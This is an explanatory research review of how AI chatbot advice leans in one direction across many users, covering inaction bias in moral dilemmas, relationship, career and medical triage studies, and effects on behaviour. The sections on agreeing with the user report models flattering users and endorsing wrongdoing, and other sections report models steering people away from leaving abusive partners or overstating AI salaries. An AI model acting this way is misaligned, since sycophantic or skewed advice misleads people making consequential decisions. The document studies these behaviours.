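# What happens when millions of people get advice that leans the same way

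## What it means for advice to lean one way

Advice has a directional bias, or lean, when it tends to err in the same direction across many people. Suppose that in one year 100,000 people ask the same chatbot whether to leave a merely tolerable job, and that half of them would do better to leave and half to stay. The chatbot advises 54,000 of them to stay. Each answer seems sensible on its own, with reasons such as an uncertain job market, thin savings, or little harm in waiting another six months. But 4,000 more people have been told to stay than should have been, and nobody could identify them by reading the answers one at a time.

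### Bias and noise

Advice can also be wrong without leaning one way. Two advisers could each advise the same 1,000 of these employees, 500 who should leave and 500 who should stay, and each get 100 cases wrong.

| | Should leave, hears "stay" | Should stay, hears "leave" | All errors | Total hearing "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 50 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Second adviser | 70 | 30 | 100 | 540 |

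S is the number of people wrongly told to stay, L is the number wrongly told to leave, and N is the number who ask. The error rate is (S + L)/N, which is 10% for both advisers, so they would get the same accuracy score. The lean is (S − L)/N, which is zero for the first adviser and 4% for the second. The first adviser's mistakes are pure noise, meaning errors that vary from case to case and have no common direction.

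A lean changes how many people are told to "stay", while noise leaves that number about where it should be. Noise still does harm, since the noisy adviser gives bad advice to 100 people, as many as the leaning one does.

The count also depends on who is asking. If 800 of the 1,000 should stay, an adviser who is wrong one time in ten, whichever answer is right, wrongly tells 80 people to leave and 20 to stay. As a result, 60 more people are told to leave than should, even though the adviser has no preference for leaving. A lean measured with invented test questions may therefore not match the lean among real users.

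### Four reasons to recommend staying put

Status quo bias means favouring the current state of affairs more than its merits warrant. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser introduced the term in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students decision problems in different versions. In one problem, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose one of four investments, two company shares and two safer securities. The neutral version presents all four as new options. In the other versions, a large part of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and switching costs almost nothing. Students were more likely to choose an investment when they already held it. Extrapolating from all their problems, the economists estimated that if two options would each draw 50% of choices in a neutral version, making one the status quo would raise its share to 59%.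 With four equally popular options, the status quo option's share would rise from 25% to 38.5%.

The pull was weaker for students with stronger preferences, so it probably matters most to people who are close to undecided, such as those in tolerable jobs. The students were answering classroom questions with nothing at stake, but the economists found a similar pattern in Harvard employees' actual choices of health plan.

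Omission bias, by contrast, is judging harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published its best-known demonstration in 1990, an experiment described in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994). Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children, and subjects named the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything below 10 per 10,000. Most subjects answered well below 9, the reluctant ones averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. Subjects were more reluctant when the deaths fell on a "risk group" that no available test could identify (Ritov and Baron, 2012, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, a reprint of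 the 1990 paper). Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias.

Status quo bias and omission bias usually favour the same choice, because keeping things as they are tends to require doing nothing. They conflict when keeping things the same requires action, as when a patient who has taken a blood-pressure drug for years must renew her prescription or it will lapse. Status quo bias favours renewing, because she is used to the drug, while omission bias favours letting the prescription lapse, because any side effect after renewing would follow from something she did. Risk aversion, a preference for a narrower range of outcomes even if the average outcome is somewhat worse, favours whichever choice is less likely to end very badly. For a patient with a history of strokes, that is probably the drug. Caution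 would mean measuring her blood pressure before deciding.

In experiments where keeping the status quo required action, omission bias often outweighed status quo bias. Baron and Ritov report that subjects in their own earlier work favoured giving up the status quo in such cases, which led them to treat status quo bias as largely a by-product of omission bias. Schweitzer, however, found some attachment to the status quo even where neither option was an omission. Both effects seem to exist, but their relative sizes remain unsettled.

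The same four motives fall into different groups in a job decision. Suppose an accountant at a shaky start-up has an offer from a government department. Status quo bias and omission bias both favour the start-up, because staying takes no action. If she had to sign a new contract to stay, status quo bias would still favour staying, but omission bias would favour letting the old contract run out. Risk aversion favours leaving, since the government job is safer. Caution would mean getting the offer in writing before resigning.

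Risk aversion and caution are not biases in themselves. Some people want a quiet life, and a good adviser takes that into account. An adviser errs by being more risk-averse than the person asking, or by recommending a wait that will turn up nothing worth knowing. A chatbot's "give it another six months" could reflect the person's own risk aversion, excessive risk aversion in the chatbot, a useful wait or a useless one, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone.

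### Against what benchmark

Advice to stay is not by itself evidence of bias, because staying can be rational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several reasons: the losses from switching may exceed the gains, the search for something better may be slow and uncertain, and a person who has already thought the matter through may reasonably decline to do it again every year. If 700 of 1,000 people who ask should stay, an adviser who tells 700 to stay has no lean, even if some of them should leave. An adviser who tells 500 to stay and 500 to leave leans heavily towards leaving, because only 300 should leave. Whether advice leans therefore depends on the benchmark, the standard of right answers used to count errors.

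The most natural benchmark is the person's later welfare, but it is also the hardest to observe, because nobody can see how the same person would have fared after choosing differently. Randomised trials address this by comparing groups. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a trial from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues assigned 2,302 UK residents to a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers measured mood and well-being straight afterwards and again two to three weeks later. That interval suits advice about sleep better than advice about resigning, whose effects may take years to appear.

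Expert judgement is quicker because experts can grade an answer before anyone acts on it. For the same trial, Luettgau and colleagues hired licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to write grading rules and score sample answers from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). This kind of grading is good at catching dangerous advice but poorly suited to detecting a lean, since "wait another six months" would probably score 0 every time. To detect a lean, a panel would have to judge how many people in a set of cases ought to leave, then compare that number with how many the chatbot advised to leave.

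A third benchmark is what human advisers would have said. If people's friends lean towards staying as much as the chatbot does, switching from friends to the chatbot doesn't change the overall balance of advice, even if that balance is wrong. This comparison is hard to make from usage records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with its chatbot Claude, found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but the researchers could not tell whom users would have asked without Claude.

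These benchmarks can conflict. A careers coach may say "stay until you have another offer" to someone who would have been happier quitting at once. Many personal questions also have no agreed answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) include among these whether to leave a relationship or change career, since the answer depends on the person's values and on information that nobody fully has.

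That is a serious problem for calling a particular answer wrong, but a less serious one for detecting status quo bias, because the 1988 method doesn't require a right answer. A researcher keeps the options fixed, changes which one is described as already in place, and checks whether the advice shifts towards that option. If it does, the advice leans towards whatever exists. Showing that this leaves anyone worse off would require separate evidence about welfare.

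### How many people ask

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and practical guidance is among their leading uses. How much of that is personal advice depends on the definition. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 analysis, covered 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, which includes schoolwork and workout tips, made up 28.3% of them, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

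Anthropic used a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people ask what they should do, typically with questions that begin "Should I…?". In a sample from March and April 2026, about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations qualified, or roughly 6%. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. About one in 65 of all the conversations sampled was therefore a request for advice about the person's own career. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, and Claude's users are not representative of the public.

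Measuring personal advice as a share of conversations understates how many people ask for it, because someone who asks about spreadsheets all year may ask only once about quitting a job. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, but that one in four of its then 800 million regular users raised the subject in a given week, and more than 40 million did so every day. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from earlier surveys and usage data that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice of any kind.

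Population surveys agree that the habit is common:

- About half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey from February of that year.
- In the same survey 20% used them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice, as a chart in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* records.
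- By June, 34% of US adults reported at least one of eight health-related uses, and 15% used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, according to Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.
- Among regular users in the UK, 31% turned to these models for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions, as Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK*.

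The increase from 20% to 34% between the two American surveys is probably due more to the longer list of uses in the second than to four months' growth. The 15% who ask whether to see a doctor are the closest match to the employee wondering whether to leave, since in both cases one possible answer is to do nothing for now. The surveys include little about careers. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but this doesn't measure how many ask whether to keep their job, so the companies' own records are a better source for that question.

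People may also underreport how often they hand a decision over. Cheng and colleagues collected about 140,000 messages from 52 regular users who donated their chat histories. The users had ranked asking AI to choose for them fourth among the ways they used it for personal questions, but it came first in their logs, and its share rose between late 2022 and August 2026. The sample is small and includes only people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone. In two public collections of conversations, users asked for a decision or a single plan in about 45% of personal requests about choosing a course of action, and for options in the rest.

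Much of this advice comes from a few products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Google's Gemini, the second most used, so if one company's model leans one way, that lean could reach a large part of a country.

### From a lean to its social result

A lean in advice changes outcomes only if some people follow the advice who would otherwise have chosen differently, and the changed choice leaves them better or worse off. Those gains and losses add up across everyone who asked for advice. They also reach people who never asked, such as an applicant waiting for a job that someone has decided to keep. How long the effects last depends on whether anyone notices the error and corrects it.

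## Which way chatbot advice leans

Chatbot advice leans in different directions on different subjects. On moral dilemmas, most models researchers have tested favour doing nothing. In replies to people with relationship problems, four low-cost models wrote much less about leaving than popular Reddit commenters did. On careers, models that had to pick one of two options favoured growth over security. When ChatGPT misjudges ordinary symptoms, it usually tells people to see a doctor when they don't need to. Some of these differences come from how researchers asked the question.

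### Moral dilemmas

The best-known evidence of a lean towards inaction comes from four studies by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) worked through the same 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine pitted self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. On the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, as Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025).

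In the group problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but when it meant doing nothing, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. If the models were simply more altruistic than people, they would have chosen the altruistic option more often in both cases, so the gap of almost 50 points probably reflects a bias toward doing nothing.

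The problems may also have differed in other ways, so for a second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions. The models still leaned towards inaction. A third study, with 491 participants, used conflicts closer to the questions people bring to chatbots. They were adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. One conflict was about helping a roommate, and another was about choosing between a partner and friends. The models again leaned strongly towards inaction, while the participants did not.

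Cheung and colleagues also found a separate tendency for models to answer "no". They asked about the same behaviour in opposite ways, such as whether someone would be wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to. People's "yes" and "no" rates differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The effect of a "no" depends on the question, since it is advice to stay if someone asks "Should I quit?" but advice to leave if they ask "Should I stay?" People probably ask about making a change more often than about carrying on, so a tendency to answer "no" would keep more of them where they are, even in a model with no lean towards inaction itself.

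All four models are now out of date. It is also unclear how much such advice changes behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed how they donated.

### Larger and newer models

Later tests suggest that larger models lean less towards inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, rewrote 218 existing dilemmas in two versions each and gave them to eight models. In one dilemma, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model is asked whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model is asked whether to step in. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first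 and dies quickly in the second. A model that answers "no" both times therefore favours inaction itself, rather than either outcome for the deer.

In all three model families that the researchers tested at two sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma less often than the smaller one. The rate fell from 55% to 30% in Google's Gemma 3, from 49% to 11% in Meta's Llama 3.1, and from 27% to 17% in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The rate was 45% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, choosing inaction in both versions of 6% of dilemmas and action in both versions of 23%. Most of these models are old.

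The rates are also higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which AI personas representing five schools of moral philosophy disagreed. The eight models averaged 30% on those dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas. Inaction was always the "no" answer, so some of the apparent lean towards inaction could come from the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

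Small changes in format can greatly change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an old Llama model reversed many of its choices when the labels "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and their order separately to find out which was shifting the answers.

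The pull differed from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest overall pull, 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Almost all of it was towards the word "no" and whichever option came last, rather than towards rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting showed only small pulls. The bias towards "no" in the 2025 study may therefore not hold for newer models. Huang did not measure whether these models favour inaction, and their developers have since released newer ones.

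Researchers can avoid the yes-or-no problem by letting models state a decision in their own words. When Huang did this and had other models classify the decisions, two different classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers. A similar method could measure a lean in ordinary advice.

Reasoning through a problem before answering may also weaken a model's lean towards inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on 1,000 requests for each of two dilemmas. When asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, o1-mini said "yes" 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, o1-mini said "yes" 40.1% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Few people would call o1-mini's greater willingness to push the man better advice, and both models are out of date,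 but the result suggests that the lean can change quickly from one generation of models to the next.

### Relationships

For relationship advice, the main evidence comes from van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, who collected 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice and had four models reply to them. He compared each reply with the highest-voted comment of reasonable length. The comparison uses a "leave ratio", which counts words:

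leave ratio = leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

The leave words include "leave", "break up", "divorce", "walk away" and "run". The stay words include "stay", "work on", "communicate", "couples therapy" and "forgive". A reply such as "You could leave, but first communicate your needs and try couples therapy" has one leave word and two stay words, so it scores 0.33.

| Source of advice | All 11,565 posts | 153 high-consensus posts |
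|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The ratio is crude because it counts "communicate" as staying, even in advice on how to announce a break-up, and "don't leave" as leaving. A ratio of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of people were told to leave. As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. They judged the human reply more inclined towards leaving in 76% of comparisons, and whenever both saw a clear difference, they agreed on its direction. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the gap, but not about its size.

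In one example of this gap, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries. The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have detected the warning signs but still given different advice.

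Reddit is an extreme benchmark, as van Nuenen acknowledges. Its voting system rewards certainty and directness, and the comparison uses only the top-voted comments. The commenters have read one side of the story and won't have to live with the consequences. A chatbot could recommend leaving less often than they do but still more often than the person's friends would, or more often than it should. The comparison doesn't show whether the people asking would be better off leaving.

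The high human score on the 153 high-consensus posts is partly built in, because a post counted as high-consensus only if at least 70% of its qualifying comments used leaving language. The models' ratios also rose on these posts, by 0.14 to 0.20, so their advice did respond to the more serious cases. The 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm are a fairer test, because van Nuenen didn't choose them by what the commenters wrote. On those posts, the Reddit ratio was 0.64 and the models' was 0.39. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them had found harm, so recognising harm moved their advice towards leaving, but not by much.

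The four models van Nuenen tested in January 2026 were low-cost ones, not the most capable available, and none came from Anthropic. He notes that limited ability could explain some of the pattern. But when he asked the models to write as Reddit commenters would, the gap in recommendations to leave narrowed by 38%, so at least part of the lean comes from their default style rather than a lack of ability.

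### Careers and money

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Growth First, Care Second?* by forcing models to choose. They took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, covering careers, friendship, and questions put to men and to women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled each option with its main value, in this case fulfilment for the city and stability for the small town. The researchers then sorted the labels into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick an option without explaining their choice.

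For any two values *i* and *j*, the winning rate is the share of dilemmas containing both in which the model picked the option labelled *i*:

R(i, j) = dilemmas where the model picks i over j ÷ dilemmas containing both i and j

A value's overall score is the average of its win rates against the other three values. On career dilemmas, growth scored 0.13 higher than security with GPT-4o, 0.15 higher with DeepSeek and 0.18 higher with Gemini. In the women's advice forum, which supplied more than half of the dilemmas, the difference was close to zero. Across all four forums, it was between 0.05 and 0.09.

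These scores don't translate directly into "leave" and "stay". Growth could mean staying with an employer for a promotion, and security could mean leaving a frightening partner. All three models gave the lowest score to connection, which includes loyalty and commitment. Security often competes with commitment in the relationship forums, so when forced to choose, the models may well have favoured leaving some relationships they would have discussed more cautiously in an open reply. The researchers did not test this.

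There are at least three reasons why the results differ from van Nuenen's:

- **The form of the answer.** An open reply can recommend a conversation, a counsellor or another month of thought, and most of those leave things as they are for now. A forced choice rules them out.
- **The subject.** The same models, answering in the same format, favoured growth on careers but not in the women's forum, which is the clearest sign that the subject matters.
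- **The benchmark.** Van Nuenen compared the models with Reddit's favourite comments, while Chen and colleagues compared values with one another and had no human answers. If people would have chosen growth even more often, a model that usually chooses it could still be too cautious.

Forcing a chatbot to answer doesn't always make its advice bolder. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) gave five models 100 questions about changes such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or moving abroad. The models could answer anywhere from "yes" to "no", or ask for more information. When the researchers pressed for a clear decision, answers moved towards "no" more often than towards "yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers moved towards "no" in about 40% of cases. These models are old, and Chen and colleagues' were only somewhat newer, so neither result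 settles how a current model would respond under pressure. A better test would give current models the same posts in both formats and compare their answers with people's.

Chatbot advice on jobs and money also leans towards AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what kind of company to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, yet it appeared in 75% of the lists overall, 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investments. When it appeared, it usually ranked first. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because no one knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list.

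Their salary test does compare the models' answers with actual pay. The models estimated salaries for 2,004 US jobs. Half were in AI, and the researchers had matched these with the other half by occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated AI salaries by 11% on average and the other salaries by 3.5%. In matched pairs, actual AI salaries were 2.7% higher, but swapping in the AI job title raised the models' estimates by 10%. All 11 models overestimated AI pay by more than other pay.

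Someone comparing their current job with an AI job would therefore see a larger raise than the market offers. This would encourage most workers to switch jobs and those already in AI to stay. It differs from status quo bias, but it could still send many people towards the same jobs.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user already thinks or wants, so its direction depends on the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models then in use endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models' answer was that the poster was not in the wrong.

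This can be consistent with the lean towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, even though they drew on the same forum. A person who describes what they did and hopes for approval gives the model something to agree with. A neutral question about what to do lacks that cue, so any lean of the model's own is easier to see.

The total effect of sycophancy depends on what users already want. Suppose that 1,000 people ask whether to leave a job, that half would do better to leave, and that the chatbot always backs whatever the person is inclined to do. If 650 are inclined to stay, the chatbot tells 650 people to stay when only 500 should, a lean of 15% towards staying. If the people who ask are mostly restless and only 350 are inclined to stay, the lean is 15% towards leaving. The same model could therefore lean in opposite directions among careers-forum regulars and the general public.

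When Cahyono and Subramanian told models "I want to do it. Agree with me", most moved towards "yes". Almost all moved towards "no" when told "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", and in some models this shifted more than 70% of answers.

Agreement can still push a population in one direction if most users start with the same belief. In a live experiment with 800 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. If most people start these conversations thinking they were right, agreement will discourage apologies across the population, even though nobody designed the model to do that.

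### Symptoms

Medical cases allow a firmer check on which way chatbot advice leans, because doctors can agree on how urgently a case needs care. When chatbots give wrong advice about ordinary symptoms, they mostly recommend care that is too urgent. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 real cases and asked whether the person needed emergency care, a non-emergency appointment or only self-care. Every model tended to recommend more care than two physicians had judged necessary. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the newest model tested, made 217 errors, and in 216 of them it recommended care that was too urgent.

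The tendency showed no steady trend across newer releases. In all 247 of GPT-3.5's errors, the advice was too urgent. That share fell to 69% for o4-mini-high and rose again in the GPT-5 series. A related study, *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, found that the advice was too urgent in 88% of errors, and that with a standard prompt the models recognised only 13% of the cases where people could safely look after themselves.

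The mix of cases affects these figures. Kopka and colleagues' set contained 13 self-care cases, where the only possible error is to recommend too much care, and two emergencies, where the only possible error is to recommend too little. The researchers chose that mix to match what people ask online, so the results reasonably reflect the lean among ordinary users, but they provide little evidence of how often the models miss emergencies.

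Other tests found errors in the opposite direction. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports results for three chatbots on cases of depression in older people, and all three recommended too little urgency more often than too much. Using the measure of lean from the previous section, the difference between the two kinds of error divided by the number of answers, the results compare as follows:

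| Test and model | Answers | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General symptoms, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 450 | 216 | 1 | 48% towards more care |
| General symptoms, o4-mini-high | 450 | 96 | 44 | 12% towards more care |
| Late-life depression, ChatGPT | 90 | 7 | 9 | 2% towards less care |
| Late-life depression, Gemini | 90 | 8 | 14 | 7% towards less care |
| Late-life depression, Doubao | 90 | 10 | 20 | 11% towards less care |

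A Japanese test, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, likewise found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when symptoms included serious warning signs. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers AI triage tools more broadly and gives ranges of 8% to 29% for too much urgency and 2% to 17% for too little.

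Advice from ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, clustered in the middle of the urgency scale and erred in both directions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. Where the right answer was clear, it recommended too much care, usually a scheduled visit to a doctor, for 65% of the cases that people could have monitored at home. It recommended too little care for 52% of emergencies, typically an appointment within a day or two when the patient needed to go to hospital immediately.

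The emergency figure rests on only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, with two versions of each. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the system missed none. Still, a pull towards the middle matters across a whole population because its direction depends on how ill the person asking is. It leads to unnecessary appointments for people with colds and sprains and delays for the few who are seriously ill.

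As with sycophancy, the opinions users bring to the conversation can also change the advice. Where two levels of urgency were reasonable, a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

### Where the lean might come from

Training from human ratings is the best-supported explanation for the lean towards inaction in moral dilemmas. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot leaned towards inaction and towards "no". The version without fine-tuning did neither, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's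 results suggest that the cause is what chatbot training rewards rather than fine-tuning itself. But the study compared versions of only one old model family, and chatbot training has several stages, so it can't show that human ratings alone cause the effect.

Ratings could have this effect because many people show omission bias and may give better marks to answers that avoid recommending action. The evidence for sycophancy is more direct. Participants in both of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. A developer who trains on such ratings will unintentionally reward agreement.

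Another possible cause is companies' caution about blame. A company risks more blame if its chatbot tells someone to leave a marriage or ignore chest pain than if it suggests counselling or a check-up. This would explain why the advice can favour both staying in relationships and seeing a doctor, which a general bias towards inaction would not easily explain. Van Nuenen considers safety training a plausible cause of the pattern in his data, but he could not separate its effect from that of averaging many opinions in the training text. Caution about blame doesn't explain the missed emergencies, and it fits poorly with the enthusiasm for AI careers, which more likely comes from the training text.

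The standards researchers use to grade advice may add to the problem. Cahyono and Subramanian had GPT-4o score open-ended replies against a safety rubric drawn from counselling psychology. The rubric rewarded replies that asked open questions and offered several perspectives, and it classed presenting a single course of action as the only correct one as unsafe. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 100% and GPT-4o 99.7%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku came last with 90% overall and 81% on questions about break-ups. It often lost marks for being direct, for example when it agreed that a user should leave a clearly abusive partner. The researchers describe its low score as a difference in philosophy rather than evidence of harmful advice.

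Counsellors have good reasons for holding back, since clients who reach their own decisions may be more likely to stand by them. But a counsellor sees the client again the next week, whereas a chatbot may get only one message. If someone will stay unless something changes her mind, a list of thoughtful questions works more like advice to stay than advice to leave. There is no sign that any developer trained a model on this rubric, but a model trained to score well on a similar one would learn to hold back from telling people to leave, even when they are in danger.

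## How far advice and defaults change what people do

Most people who get personal advice from a chatbot later say they followed it, but it is much less clear whether the advice changed what they did. The evidence is better for defaults, the options that apply unless people choose otherwise, because researchers can compare what large groups did with and without them. Defaults can change behaviour a great deal at first, but they have added much less to retirement savings than early results suggested.

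### What people say they did with the advice

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o whether they had followed its advice. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said yes. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed only hobbies but had also received suggestions.

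When the researchers told the model to put safety first or to recommend concrete actions, the share of people who followed its advice did not reliably change. Giving it the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Everyday chatbots may have far more information about their users than this one had, so their effect could be larger.

The share of people who followed advice did not differ reliably between low and high stakes, which a language model graded by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the advice was. The severity of the problem mattered more. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems and least likely when they rated the problem as very severe, though 62% of that group still said they had followed it. By topic, the share was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers,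 and only the gap between health and careers was statistically reliable.

Most of these conversations were about fairly minor matters, so the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to advice to resign or divorce. The comparisons by severity and stakes also can't show what caused the differences, because participants chose their own problems.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who said they had followed the advice reported feeling better than those who had not, and the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice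 is.

### Why following advice is not the same as compliance

Compliance is the share of people who do what the chatbot recommends and would not have done it otherwise:

compliance = share who do X after advice to do X − share who would have done X anyway

The trial measured only the first of these two shares, and it relied on people's own reports. Someone who had already booked a doctor's appointment when GPT-4o suggested one would count as having followed the advice, and someone who took up one suggestion out of five might count too. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may also misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good.

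The share of people who say they followed advice can be much larger than the share whose behavior it changed. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot advises 100 people to see a doctor and 75 later say they went. If ten of those 75 never went and 40 would have gone anyway, the advice changed what 25 people did, a third of the number who said they went.

The difference of 16 percentage points between 75.6% and the control group's 59.5% doesn't measure compliance either. The control group received advice about other things, so the number of people who would have called the doctor without being told to can't be estimated from its answers. Its high figure does suggest that many people will say they followed a chatbot's suggestions even when the suggestions mattered little.

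Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising. This is one sign that the advice did more than confirm existing plans, since people are unlikely to be surprised by a suggestion to do what they already intended. But the link is only a correlation, based on the same self-reports.

Researchers could measure the effect of advice directly by choosing its direction at random, as the economist Steven Levitt did by tossing coins for people who were torn over a decision. A chatbot could encourage half of a group of undecided employees to stay in their jobs and the other half to leave, and researchers could then compare how many in each half left. Such a trial would be hard to justify for serious decisions because it would knowingly give some people advice that was wrong for them.

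### When the choice costs money

Maier and colleagues tested advice on a smaller decision that involved real money. People entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so a generous choice could cost that person money. Some people first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. Of the 572 people in the final sample, about 420 decided on a donation and the rest acted as human advisers.

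People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though people rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

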